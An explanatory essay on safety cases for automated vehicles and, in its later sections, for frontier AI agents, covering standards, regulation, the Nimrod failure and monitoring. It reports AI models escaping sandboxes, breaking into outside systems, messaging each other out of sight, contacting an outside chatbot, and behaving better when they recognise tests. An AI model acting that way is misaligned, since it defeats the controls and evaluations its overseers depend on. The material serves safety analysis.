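A crash record covers only conditions a fleet has already encountered, and a proof about a runtime monitor covers only the danger the monitor measures. An assurance case has to connect this evidence, and it can fail where two sound pieces don't connect. Carmakers used to argue for safety by collecting the documents that each standard requires. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) calls this insufficient for automated driving and proposes that engineers develop the argument along with the design.

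### The top of the argument

In the York guidance, SACE, Hawkins and colleagues start with the claim that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. They support it with the two claims already described, that the system is safe inside its defined operating context and that it remains safe outside it. This context consists of the operational domain, the tasks the system performs by itself and the scenarios it can meet there.

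To support the first claim, developers list the hazardous scenarios and write a safe operating concept, which specifies how the system must behave to keep the risk from each scenario acceptable. They then show that the design satisfies this concept for the whole vehicle, its subsystems and their components. At each level, they show that the design meets every safety requirement and has not introduced new dangerous failures.

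Even if all of this is correct, the system could still be unsafe, because a team can deal with every hazard it lists and still have missed one. Hawkins and colleagues therefore ask for separate arguments for confidence that the context is complete and correct, that the hazard list is too, and that a system which follows the safe operating concept avoids the hazards. They think autonomy affects these parts of a case most, because developers have more chances to overlook something when a machine makes its own decisions in a changing environment.

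The guidance assumes that someone has already defined "sufficiently safe". Defining it is difficult because people may tolerate less risk from a machine than from a person, and because autonomy adds some risks while it removes others. The guidance also covers only work done before deployment, although its top claim applies to the system's whole life. A developer who followed it perfectly would still need evidence from the system in operation to support that claim.

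### A shuttle loses its link in fog

The urban shuttle from the earlier examples may drive only when visibility is at least 100 metres and its data link has not been down for more than 10 seconds. Suppose it is halfway round its 4 km loop when fog cuts visibility to 30 metres and the link fails. It is now outside its domain on two counts, so the second half of the SACE argument applies.

SACE describes a hazardous scenario by combining what the system is doing, the state of its surroundings and a decision it makes. Here the shuttle is carrying passengers round the loop, there is fog and no link, and it decides to keep driving at its usual 25 km/h. The company's answer is a fallback in which the shuttle slows down, drives to the next lay-by and waits there. The claim is that the shuttle reaches the lay-by at an acceptable risk of collision. With invented figures, the company could support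 it like this:

| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The shuttle notices that the link has failed. | Engineers cut the link 200 times, and the fallback started after 10 seconds each time. |
| In fog it slows to 10 km/h, so it can stop within the distance it can see. | It needs 3.3 metres to stop. In 300 trials in a fog chamber, it always detected a child-sized dummy at least 12 metres away. |
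| It can always reach a lay-by. | A survey found lay-bys no more than 500 metres apart, or three minutes at 10 km/h. |

The stopping distance assumes that the shuttle takes half a second to respond and then brakes gently, at 2 m/s², because some passengers are standing. By the 3/n rule, 300 trials without a miss support a miss rate below 1%, at least for dummies in that chamber.

Reviewers can attack this argument with defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim or a step. One reviewer asks how the shuttle detects fog. It gets visibility readings from the town's weather station, over the link that has just failed. If fog arrives after the link is lost, the shuttle will continue to the lay-by at 25 km/h, the speed it uses for this fallback in clear weather. At that speed it needs 15.5 metres to stop, and it may not detect a child until the child is 12 metres away. Each item of evidence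 in the table is accurate, but the argument covers fog and a lost link only as separate problems.

The company can fix this without adding a sensor by making the shuttle slow to 10 km/h whenever it loses its link, whatever the weather.

A second reviewer points out that the claim covers any collision, but the evidence covers only what the shuttle might hit. The shuttle's low speed protects a child in front of it but endangers its passengers when a car approaches from behind. A driver travelling at 50 km/h who takes two seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 32 metres to avoid the shuttle, and would hit it if they first saw its rear lights from 30 metres.

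A speed of 18 km/h satisfies both reviewers, because the shuttle can stop in just under 9 metres and the driver behind needs only about 24 metres. But the fog trials took place at 10 km/h, so the company has to repeat them at 18 km/h. A driver who looks away for three seconds would still hit the shuttle. The company should record that as a remaining risk and decide whether to accept it or to stop the service when fog is forecast.

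### UL 4600

The American standard UL 4600 sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product must address. The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), requires a case built from claims and offers long lists of prompts, mostly about light road vehicles. The third edition added autonomous trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Vehicle Technology* (2023), and also covers other products that operate without human supervision.

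The prompts are useful mainly for finding the 41st hazard. A prompt about functions that share a data link might have led the shuttle's designers to the weather reading before a reviewer found it. But the lists are open-ended, and the scope statement of the standard, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient". A company that answers every prompt still has to look for hazards specific to its own vehicle.

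*Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* explains that UL 4600 supplies criteria for judging a safety case but does not prescribe what one looks like. This lets a truck company and a maker of warehouse robots use the same standard, but it makes the result depend heavily on the assessor. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) treats the standard as a complement to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, which it considers insufficient by themselves for cars at Level 3 and above.

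### UN Regulation No. 185

The United Nations' draft Regulation No. 185 would give the safety case a legal role that UL 4600, a voluntary standard, does not have by itself. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) lists the vehicles it covers as cars, buses, goods vehicles and some small four-wheelers. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* reports that regulators adopted identical requirements under two international agreements, so a description of one set largely fits the other. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's analysis of a draft from early 2026, describes these main duties:

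- The manufacturer runs a safety management system, meaning the company's responsibilities and procedures for safety from development to the end of the vehicle's life. Internal and external auditors check it periodically.
- It tests the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and shows that its simulation tools are credible.
- It writes a safety case to show that the system is free from unreasonable risk.
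- It monitors vehicles in service, investigates safety problems, reports them to the authorities and updates its list of hazards.
- It fits each vehicle with a recorder that stores safety data in a standard format.

Authorities can ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests if they doubt the evidence. Simulations, track tests and road trials have different weaknesses, so they are most useful when engineers compare their results. For the shuttle, a simulator can run thousands of variations of a child stepping out in fog, track tests can show whether the real sensors detect a dummy as far away as the simulated ones do, and road trials can show how other drivers behave behind a slow vehicle.

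The two documents overlap but serve different purposes:

| | UL 4600 | Draft Regulation No. 185 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary, unless a law or contract requires it | Binding on approvals in the countries that apply it, once in force |
| Main help to the developer | Detailed prompts about what the case should cover | Common duties and a route to market |
| Who reviews the case | An independent assessor, who may work for the developer | The authority that grants the approval |
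| After release | Indicators tied to the claims in the case | Monitoring, investigation and reports to the authorities |

Neither document sets a maximum crash rate. The UN rules require that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but Sidley points out that they contain no objective, numerical performance requirements. This avoids applying a number suited to a motorway truck to a parking shuttle, but it makes the safety judgement depend heavily on the comparison with human drivers.

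### The competent and careful driver

An automated driving system must perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. How strict this requirement is depends on how it is tested, though it sounds stricter than matching the average driver.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, and the car can brake at 7 m/s². A driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds stops just in time. One who takes 1.5 seconds hits the pedestrian at about 42 km/h. Both could pass for competent and careful, so a manufacturer that chose the slower-reacting driver as its reference could count a serious collision as acceptable.

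Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs leaves this choice to manufacturers, who should explain it. They may model a reference driver, compare behaviour or combine methods, and no method is presumed better than another. They should also select and interpret data about human drivers appropriately. This flexibility is reasonable while nobody has settled on the best method, but it means that two authorities could judge the same car differently. Authorities should at least ask how the result changes with a stricter reference driver.

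The European Union already has a comparable requirement. Under its current rules (EUR-Lex), manufacturers of fully automated vehicles must document that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks to occupants and other road users.

### From the vote to the road

The UN forum that sets vehicle rules voted for the regulation on 24 June 2026. The objection period set by the United Nations notice ends in late January 2027, so the regulation will take longer to enter into force than the month or so that UN News expected in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. Unless enough countries object to block it, the regulation enters into force on the day it counts as adopted. A country can accept the regulation but announce that it will not begin to apply it on that date.

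Under this agreement, a vehicle approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks, as CTV News explains. A weak review by one authority could therefore put unsafe vehicles on the roads of many countries. At a January meeting, Switzerland asked whether a provision on the authorities' competencies also applied to countries that receive a vehicle approved elsewhere. Britain answered that it applied only to the authority granting the approval, according to GlobalAutoRegs' record of the meeting.

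The United States, Canada and China supported the same requirements under the second agreement, which has no mutual recognition. Each country has to decide how to bring them into its own law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) says a country that cannot do so notifies the forum and gives the reason. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into federal rules, partly because US vehicle standards have to be specific and objective. American manufacturers also certify their own vehicles rather than applying for approval. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases, and is taking comments until 31 July 2027.

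The guidance that explains the UN rules is not final either. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) records that the forum may adopt it in March 2027, about six weeks after the regulation takes effect. More seriously, some requirements in the regulation have no matching assessment provision, and some assessment provisions have no matching requirement. Britain listed these mismatches in September. A manufacturer whose safety case includes a requirement with no assessment provision may not know what evidence an authority will accept.

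A second phase of work has until January 2029 to propose amendments. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the motoring federation FIA described the two sets of rules as the beginning of an evolving framework and not "the definitive validation of this technology".

### Indicators tied to claims

An approved case starts to go out of date as soon as the vehicle enters service, because roads change, phone companies move their masts and engineers update the software. Safety performance indicators help the company notice when a claim in the case has stopped being true. Each one is a quantity that the company measures in service, with a threshold linked to a particular claim.

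Suppose the shuttle company's risk estimate assumes that the fleet loses its link for more than 10 seconds twice a month. In March it happens seven times, and nobody is hurt. If the true average is still 2, and the losses are independent, the Poisson formula gives the chance of exactly k losses in a month:

P(k) = e⁻² × 2ᵏ / k!

The chances of 0 to 6 losses add up to 99.5%, so the chance of 7 or more is about 0.5%. Bad luck is possible, but the company should suspect that the claim is wrong and recalculate the risk with the higher figure, which it can do before any crash occurs.

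As with a plant's safety trip, a lower threshold catches more real changes but raises more false alarms. If the true average doubled to 4, a threshold of 7 would catch it in only about 11% of months. A threshold of 5 would catch it in 37%, but it would also raise a false alarm in about 5% of months when nothing had changed. With 50 indicators set at that level, the company would get two or three false alarms a month. It could reduce the problem by adding up several months of data before deciding, but it would then react later.

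The company also has to check whether the fleet has grown and whether the losses share a cause. If the fleet has tripled since the company wrote the case, it should expect 6 losses a month, and 7 or more would occur in about 39% of months. If one failed mast caused five of the seven losses, the Poisson formula does not apply, and the company has a common-cause failure to investigate, which may matter more than the monthly total.

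Indicators can measure harm, such as crashes and injuries, or precursors, such as near misses. The European Commission tested several precursors on recordings of human driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the distance to the vehicle ahead would rank a crash as more dangerous than a sample of normal driving about 88% of the time, and time to collision would do so about 83% of the time. Both are useful, but like other near-miss measures taken from human driving, they may predict automated vehicles' crashes less well.

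### Software updates

Engineers need to know which claims an update affects. If the shuttle company retrains the network that detects pedestrians, it has to repeat the fog trials, but the survey of lay-bys still holds. If it changes the braking software, it has to recheck the stopping distances and every claim that uses them. A well-organised case lets engineers trace these effects because it links each claim to its evidence and each piece of evidence to the version they tested.

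This is much harder for end-to-end driving systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions. Retraining could change any part of the vehicle's behaviour and so affect almost all the test evidence at once. Japan has asked the UN group to consider whether such systems need their own requirements. GlobalAutoRegs lists Japan's concerns as limited insight into the model's decisions, results that are hard to reproduce and difficulty finding the cause of an accident.

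The Netherlands has proposed that authorities check how a company manages its AI, including its data, tests, changes and monitoring in service, so that they don't have to reapprove the AI after each model update. Companies could then correct dangerous faults quickly, and few authorities could examine every update anyway. But companies could still release a bad update, so authorities should keep the right to see the evidence for any update that affects a major claim, and companies should be able to return the fleet to the previous version.

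### Reports and restrictions

Companies hold most of the data on their own vehicles, so regulators depend on what the companies report. The draft UN guidance includes reporting templates and thresholds for what counts as a critical occurrence, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Common definitions make it harder to leave out an awkward event, but companies can still do so. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA did not mention that its robotaxi had dragged a woman. A regulator can reduce this risk by requiring the original recordings as well as the company's account.

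Reports protect people only if someone acts on them. A regulator can withdraw part of a permission while the rest of a service continues, as California's DMV did when it banned Waymo's driverless freeway trips. In safety-case terms, the DMV rejected the claim about freeways but kept the claim about city streets in place.

A company and its regulator can agree on such steps in advance. The shuttle's case might state that after seven link losses in a month, the shuttles stay off the part of the loop with the fewest lay-bys until the company has found the cause. A written rule makes it harder for managers under commercial pressure to explain away a bad month. But the rule can be too rigid, so the regulator should be able to act earlier if a single event is serious enough.

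### The Nimrod safety case

One serious failure of a safety case involved a crewed aircraft, a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked and ignited on a very hot air duct. The design had contained this hazard for decades.

The Nimrod already had a safety case, which BAE Systems had prepared for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The people who produced it assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the case as paperwork to complete. BAE left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to the ministry. The case covered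 the area where the fire probably started, but it underestimated the chance of a fuel leak there.

The case also had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ supported the sign-off without having read BAE's reports.

Haddon-Cave criticised the careless work, but he also considered the safety case the best opportunity to prevent the accident, because it required people to examine the kind of danger that destroyed the aircraft. The finished document gave the ministry a reason to stop looking for such dangers. A bad safety case can therefore be worse than none, and its length and technical language make its faults harder to notice.

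### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that asking people to show that a system is safe leads them to look for evidence that it is and give too little weight to evidence that it isn't. This confirmation bias affects even honest and capable people. Leveson would ask engineers to show how the system could be unsafe, which is the purpose of hazard analysis.

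On this view, the shuttle's table is a typical product of the method. Someone needed evidence that the shuttle could stop in fog, designed a trial to provide it and got 300 successes. The task did not encourage that person to ask where the fog reading came from.

Leveson also objects that there is very little evidence that safety cases make systems safer. A NASA-funded study by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2017), *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"*, drew on more than 50 publications and interviews with nearly a dozen practitioners to examine seven claimed benefits. Publications and interviews like these can help explain how a case might improve safety, but they can't measure how many accidents cases prevent. A fall in accidents after an industry adopts safety cases doesn't prove that the cases caused it, either. Britain required them for offshore oil platforms after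 the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988, but it changed the regulator and many working practices at around the same time.

Direct evidence that safety cases work would be very hard to collect. Suppose 100 companies each have a serious accident once in 100 years, and half of them adopt safety cases that prevent 30% of accidents. Researchers would need roughly 300 years to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The lack of proof is therefore only weak evidence that safety cases don't work. But without that proof, regulators have centred their rules on safety cases based largely on expert opinion.

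Testing whether a structured assurance case helps reviewers find mistakes would take much less time than testing whether it prevents accidents. Researchers could plant known flaws in the documents for an imaginary vehicle, give some reviewers a structured case and others the same evidence without one, and count the flaws each group finds.

### Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who have worked on assurance for decades, accept much of this criticism and want to make cases more rigorous. They set out their approach in *Assurance 2.0* (2020) and later papers. Its main demands are:

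- Each step must state why the supporting claims are enough to establish the claim above them. In the shuttle's case, someone would have had to justify moving from "it hits nobody" to "there is no collision".
- The authors must look for defeaters, record them and either answer them or accept them openly as remaining doubts.
- The finished argument should be indefeasible, meaning that the authors are confident no credible new information would change the decision.
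- Evidence must distinguish a true claim from a false one, so authors have to consider how likely they would be to see the same evidence if the claim were false.

Much of the evidence in a weak case fails the last demand. Suppose reviewers sign off 95% of good hazard analyses, but also 80% of bad ones. A signature then multiplies the odds that an analysis is good by only 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2. If the reviewers signed off only 10% of bad analyses, a signature would multiply the odds by 9.5. QinetiQ's support for the Nimrod case was almost no evidence that the case was good, because an adviser who has not read the reports will support a bad case as readily as a good one.

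Defeaters only partly answer Leveson's objection. They require people to look for doubts about the argument, and later reviewers can see which objections the authors considered. But the same people may write both the argument and the defeaters, and they can fill a case with objections that are easy to refute. The people who judge that there is "no credible new information" may also share a blind spot. For example, the shuttle's designers could sincerely have called their argument indefeasible before anyone asked about the weather station.

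Some researchers propose calculating a numerical confidence for the whole case. Graydon and Holloway (2017) reviewed such methods in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* and showed that they can produce implausible results. An overall confidence figure of 97% may therefore deserve less trust than a short list of remaining doubts.

### Who should look for the flaws?

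Independent reviewers can help with confirmation bias because they have no design to defend. They need time, access to the raw evidence and the authority to delay a release, all of which cost the developer money. It also matters who pays them and whether they would lose future work by giving bad news.

A second reviewer finds fewer additional flaws if the two reviewers think alike. If each independently finds 60% of serious flaws, together they miss 16%. But suppose neither can recognise 20% of the flaws, and each independently finds 75% of the rest. Each still finds 60% overall, but together they miss 25%. A software specialist and a bus driver may therefore find more of the shuttle's problems than two software specialists.

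AI models can also review assurance cases, and they can read a case of several hundred pages after every update. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) turned established review criteria into rules and had four language models apply them to assurance cases. Most of the models reviewed reasonably well, and DeepSeek-R1 did best, but the researchers concluded that people still had to refine the reviews. Much stronger models have appeared since, so this result probably understates what AI can do now.

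Even a better model could find only the problems that show up in the documents it is given. It could detect that the shuttle's case omits the source of the fog reading, or that 300 trials used only one size of dummy. But if nobody had recorded that a hot duct runs close to a leaking fuel joint, someone with permission to open the panels would have to find it by inspection.

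## Do these methods carry over to general-purpose AI agents?

An assurance case for a shuttle covers a machine with one job, but an AI agent can do much of the work that people do at a computer. An agent combines a language model with a program that runs it in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as opening a file or sending a message, and the program carries it out and returns the result. This repeats until the model signals that the task is finished. The person who set the task may see only the final result, hours later.

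OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Nobody can follow that many agents step by step, so developers have begun to borrow the safety case from older industries. One way to see how well it fits is to imagine a company telling an office agent to move 1,200 supplier records into a new accounting system and pay the invoices that are due.

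### From capability tests to staged review

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a safety case for a frontier AI model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models. In its example, anyone with a free account can use the model, and the risk is unacceptable if the model has at least a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The developer argues that the model lacks the ability to cause such an event, and supports this with tests of dangerous abilities.

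This "inability argument" stops working once a model gains the ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) accepted such arguments for models that could not yet pose certain severe risks. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. The developer of such a model must instead argue that the safeguards will hold or that the model will not use the ability to do harm. *Safety Cases* (2024) rated sixteen possible arguments for practicality, strength and usefulness with very powerful systems, and none received the top rating on all three.

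Researchers at York, including some who wrote the SACE guidance, start from how a model is used rather than from the model itself. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) links three levels of argument. The ethical level covers who benefits and who bears the risk. The system level applies SACE to the whole system that contains the model. The model level covers the AI component, whether its developers trained it for one purpose or many. The researchers argue that a general-purpose model cannot produce harm on its own. Even if a model can explain how to make a biological weapon, the harm also requires a malicious user with the resources to make one.

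In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that most frontier safety cases begin too late. A developer tests a finished model, finds nothing alarming and argues that it is safe to release. Aircraft makers also test their products, but they rely mainly on engineering decisions made during development to reduce risk.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed making part of the safety argument earlier, by requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and admits it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. A colleague outside the training team writes a dissent report on weaknesses in the argument, and each senior reviewer can veto the run, as 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*.

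In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into three stages. The model and its safeguards have to pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. 日本時事新聞 describes the stages like this:

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated machines with no internet connection | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | The internet, company messages, source code and internal infrastructure | Training the model to behave as intended, filters for dangerous requests and actions, monitoring |
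| Public release | A far wider range of users, tasks and settings | Training and filters, plus investigations after the event |

### An operating domain made of permissions

The research stage resembles a driverless mine because the developer controls the surroundings. A company can do the same for its office agent by giving it access to only two accounting systems and one mailbox. Conventional software can enforce these limits, so the agent does not have to recognise them itself.

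Permissions specify what the agent can access, but not the situations it will face. Suppose a supplier emails to say that its bank details have changed. Whether the message is genuine or an attempted fraud, the agent is using a permitted mailbox for a permitted purpose. The shuttle's developers could at least specify a limit for rain, but nobody has a comparable measure of how far an office task differs from the tasks in the tests.

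The number of possible cases is also far larger than for a vehicle. An agent that chooses among 20 tools at each of 50 steps has about 10⁶⁵ possible sequences of tool choices, before counting the different inputs it could give each tool. Buhl and colleagues accept that the operating context of a frontier model will often be open-ended use by many people. A context that broad excludes very little, so the rest of the safety case has to cover almost any use. York's approach avoids this by assuring one deployment at a time, but the context is open-ended again if a company lets employees give its agent any task they like.

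### Hazards that nobody listed

Engineers can analyse the office agent's hazards in the usual way. One hazardous state is a payment waiting to go to an unverified account. This leads to harm only if the account belongs to a fraudster, but the company can detect and remove the hazard without knowing whether it does.

Developers of frontier models mostly use much broader categories. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers "catastrophic" risks under a California law and "systemic" risks under the EU's AI Act. These categories identify the harms to avoid, but engineers still have to work out which detectable states could lead to them.

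During an internal hacking test in July 2026, OpenAI's models got past the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other also used an internal software package service to post messages to one another (日本時事新聞). A review of each agent's sandbox, the restricted environment in which it runs, could have missed this hazard because it arose in a service the agents shared.

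### When stopping leaves a mess

OpenAI's counterpart to an industrial plant's safety trip is a central system called Control Room. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also does so if the system itself fails. A shut-off valve that closes when it loses power is fail-safe in the same way.

The 35 seconds begin only when a person or program gives the order. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training exploited a fault in its network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. A monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours. An agent that acts every five seconds would take about 1,800 actions in that time, compared with 7 in 35 seconds. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models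 until 1 October and added two independent layers of barriers. Research jobs now stop automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

Stopping an agent quickly can still cause damage. If the office agent is halted after paying an invoice but before marking it as paid, the next agent may pay it again. Engineers can prevent some of this by having the agent work on a copy of the records and switching to the copy only when it is complete. That doesn't help with a payment that has left the bank or an email that someone has read. The agent therefore needs a planned fallback, much as an aircraft does, and the company should have a person confirm irreversible steps.

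Stopping a model also doesn't remove what it has already contributed to other models. Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should track every later use of a misaligned model's output, such as training data or grades, so that they can remove its effects (IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026)).

### A monitor that has to read

A few lines of conventional code can block any payment that exceeds $500 or goes to an account outside an approved list, whatever reasons the agent gives. Engineers can verify such a monitor as they would a drone's geofence. They have no equally simple check for whether a letter to a supplier is misleading, or whether the agent has skipped a comparison it claims to have made.

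OpenAI uses other models to examine the reasoning and actions of models in training, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026). These monitors can interpret far more than a fixed rule can, but they are also learned components that nobody can fully verify. If the agent and its monitor learned from similar data, a misleading email that fools the agent may also fool the monitor.

A plant's safety trip measures pressure with its own sensor, but a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning depends partly on what the agent writes. OpenAI points out that a model is easier to monitor if it writes its intention to cheat in its reasoning. Records of payments and network connections are better evidence where they exist.

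### Tests that an agent may recognise

If the office agent pays 3,000 invoices without an error, the 3/n rule puts its error rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to similar invoices and the same version of the model. The result provides almost no evidence about the agent's ability to negotiate a lease.

As in aviation, operating experience alone cannot practically show that disasters are rare enough. Showing that a model meets the limit in Buhl and colleagues' illustration would take 30 million years without such an event. Developers therefore have to rely on tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, which have a weakness that tests of brakes do not.

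Suppose an agent would misbehave in 10% of real tasks. If it behaved the same way under test, it would have about a 1 in 38,000 chance of getting through 100 test tasks without misbehaving. But if it recognised 95% of the tests and behaved well in those, it would misbehave in only 0.5% of test tasks, and its chance of getting through all 100 without misbehaving would be about 61%. Adding more tests of the same kind would help only when the agent failed to recognise them.

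In its guidelines, OpenAI asks developers to track whether models change their behaviour when they notice they are being tested. It also replays records of real programming sessions, which may be harder to distinguish from ordinary work. The office company could let its agent make small real payments first, with a person checking a random sample afterwards. This would produce better evidence, although an agent that behaves well with $50 may not behave well with $50,000.

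### Teams that check less

Good evidence about a single agent may not apply to a team. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same tasks to one agent and to a team of nine agents, all using the same model, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. They tested five of Anthropic's Claude models, typically running each about 30 times in each arrangement.

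In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The test group had 28 sepsis cases among 100 patients. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so catching 95% of cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient, and the agents had to choose which goal to miss.

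Teams sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The difference was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 and 1 with the two other models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from the same team's results on another task.

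The researchers suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Transcripts from the sepsis task support this. Mythos Preview teams ran the complete program on real data less often than single agents did, discovered harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix it when they did. Across all five models, single agents scored about 24 points higher than teams. Adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points. The evidence was weaker in the news task, where the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

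The researchers then tried different ways of organising the sepsis teams.

| Change to the team | Gain in sepsis cases caught | Share of gain explained by the three behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 13 points (could be chance) | 74% |
| Written safety specification from the manager | 15 points | 6% |
| One programmer as safety lead, allowed to change any file | 26 points | 76% |
| Safety specification and safety lead together | 32 points | 62% |

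Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that safety was their personal responsibility was not enough either. Appointing a safety lead worked better, probably because one agent then had both the duty to check the whole program and the authority to fix it. The written specification hardly changed how often teams tested the program, and Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made the teams' decisions more cautious.

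The combination was also the most reliable in the news task, although with Opus 4.6 it closed only part of the gap. In ten consulting tasks, an independent ethics lead raised the ethical conduct scores of teams using Opus 4.1 above the single agent's.

These results come from one company's models, and in the main tasks, no agent could meet all the goals at once. Another Claude model labelled the transcripts knowing how each run had ended, which could exaggerate the link between checking and safety, although it had to support each label with a quotation. A company that uses a team of agents should still assign one of them to check the complete result, and should test the agents together.

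### Early warning or unearned confidence?

Supporters of frontier safety cases value the method even when the case is incomplete. Buhl and colleagues argue that an explicit argument helps developers and outsiders find weaknesses in a risk assessment. For example, asking what state the office agent leaves behind when it stops can expose the double-payment problem before any money is lost. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, a summary of expert disagreement, adds that writing a case makes researchers confront rare failures that standard tests might miss.

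Sceptics in the same summary share Leveson's concern about confirmation bias, and they doubt that safety cases will change the least responsible companies much. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, would prefer developers to concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case consists largely of evidence about risk, collected throughout development, so this objection applies mainly to cases written at the end of development. But the Nimrod case went wrong even though its industry understood fuel leaks and hot pipes. Developers of AI agents know much less about the hazards of their systems, so they can more easily write a convincing case that leaves out the most important hazard.

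Commercial pressure adds to the danger. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that two employees warned executives about security months before OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment, and that the executives ignored them. OpenAI had also promised in writing to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards, but *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (Fortune, 2026) notes that this promise was voluntary. The new vetoes and dissent reports address this weakness, but they will work only if people use them even when doing so could delay a release. In November, OpenAI also began a pilot in which four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, assess its models and safeguards from inside the company (OpenAI,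 *Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

The sceptics have the stronger argument about general release, where neither the tasks nor the hazards are fixed, but the supporters are more convincing about agents like the invoice payer, because a company can limit its tools, block bad payments with simple code and count its errors. A safety case for a general-purpose model could therefore state which uses have such controls and error counts. A regulator could then allow those uses and withhold permission for the others, as California's DMV did with Waymo's freeway trips.
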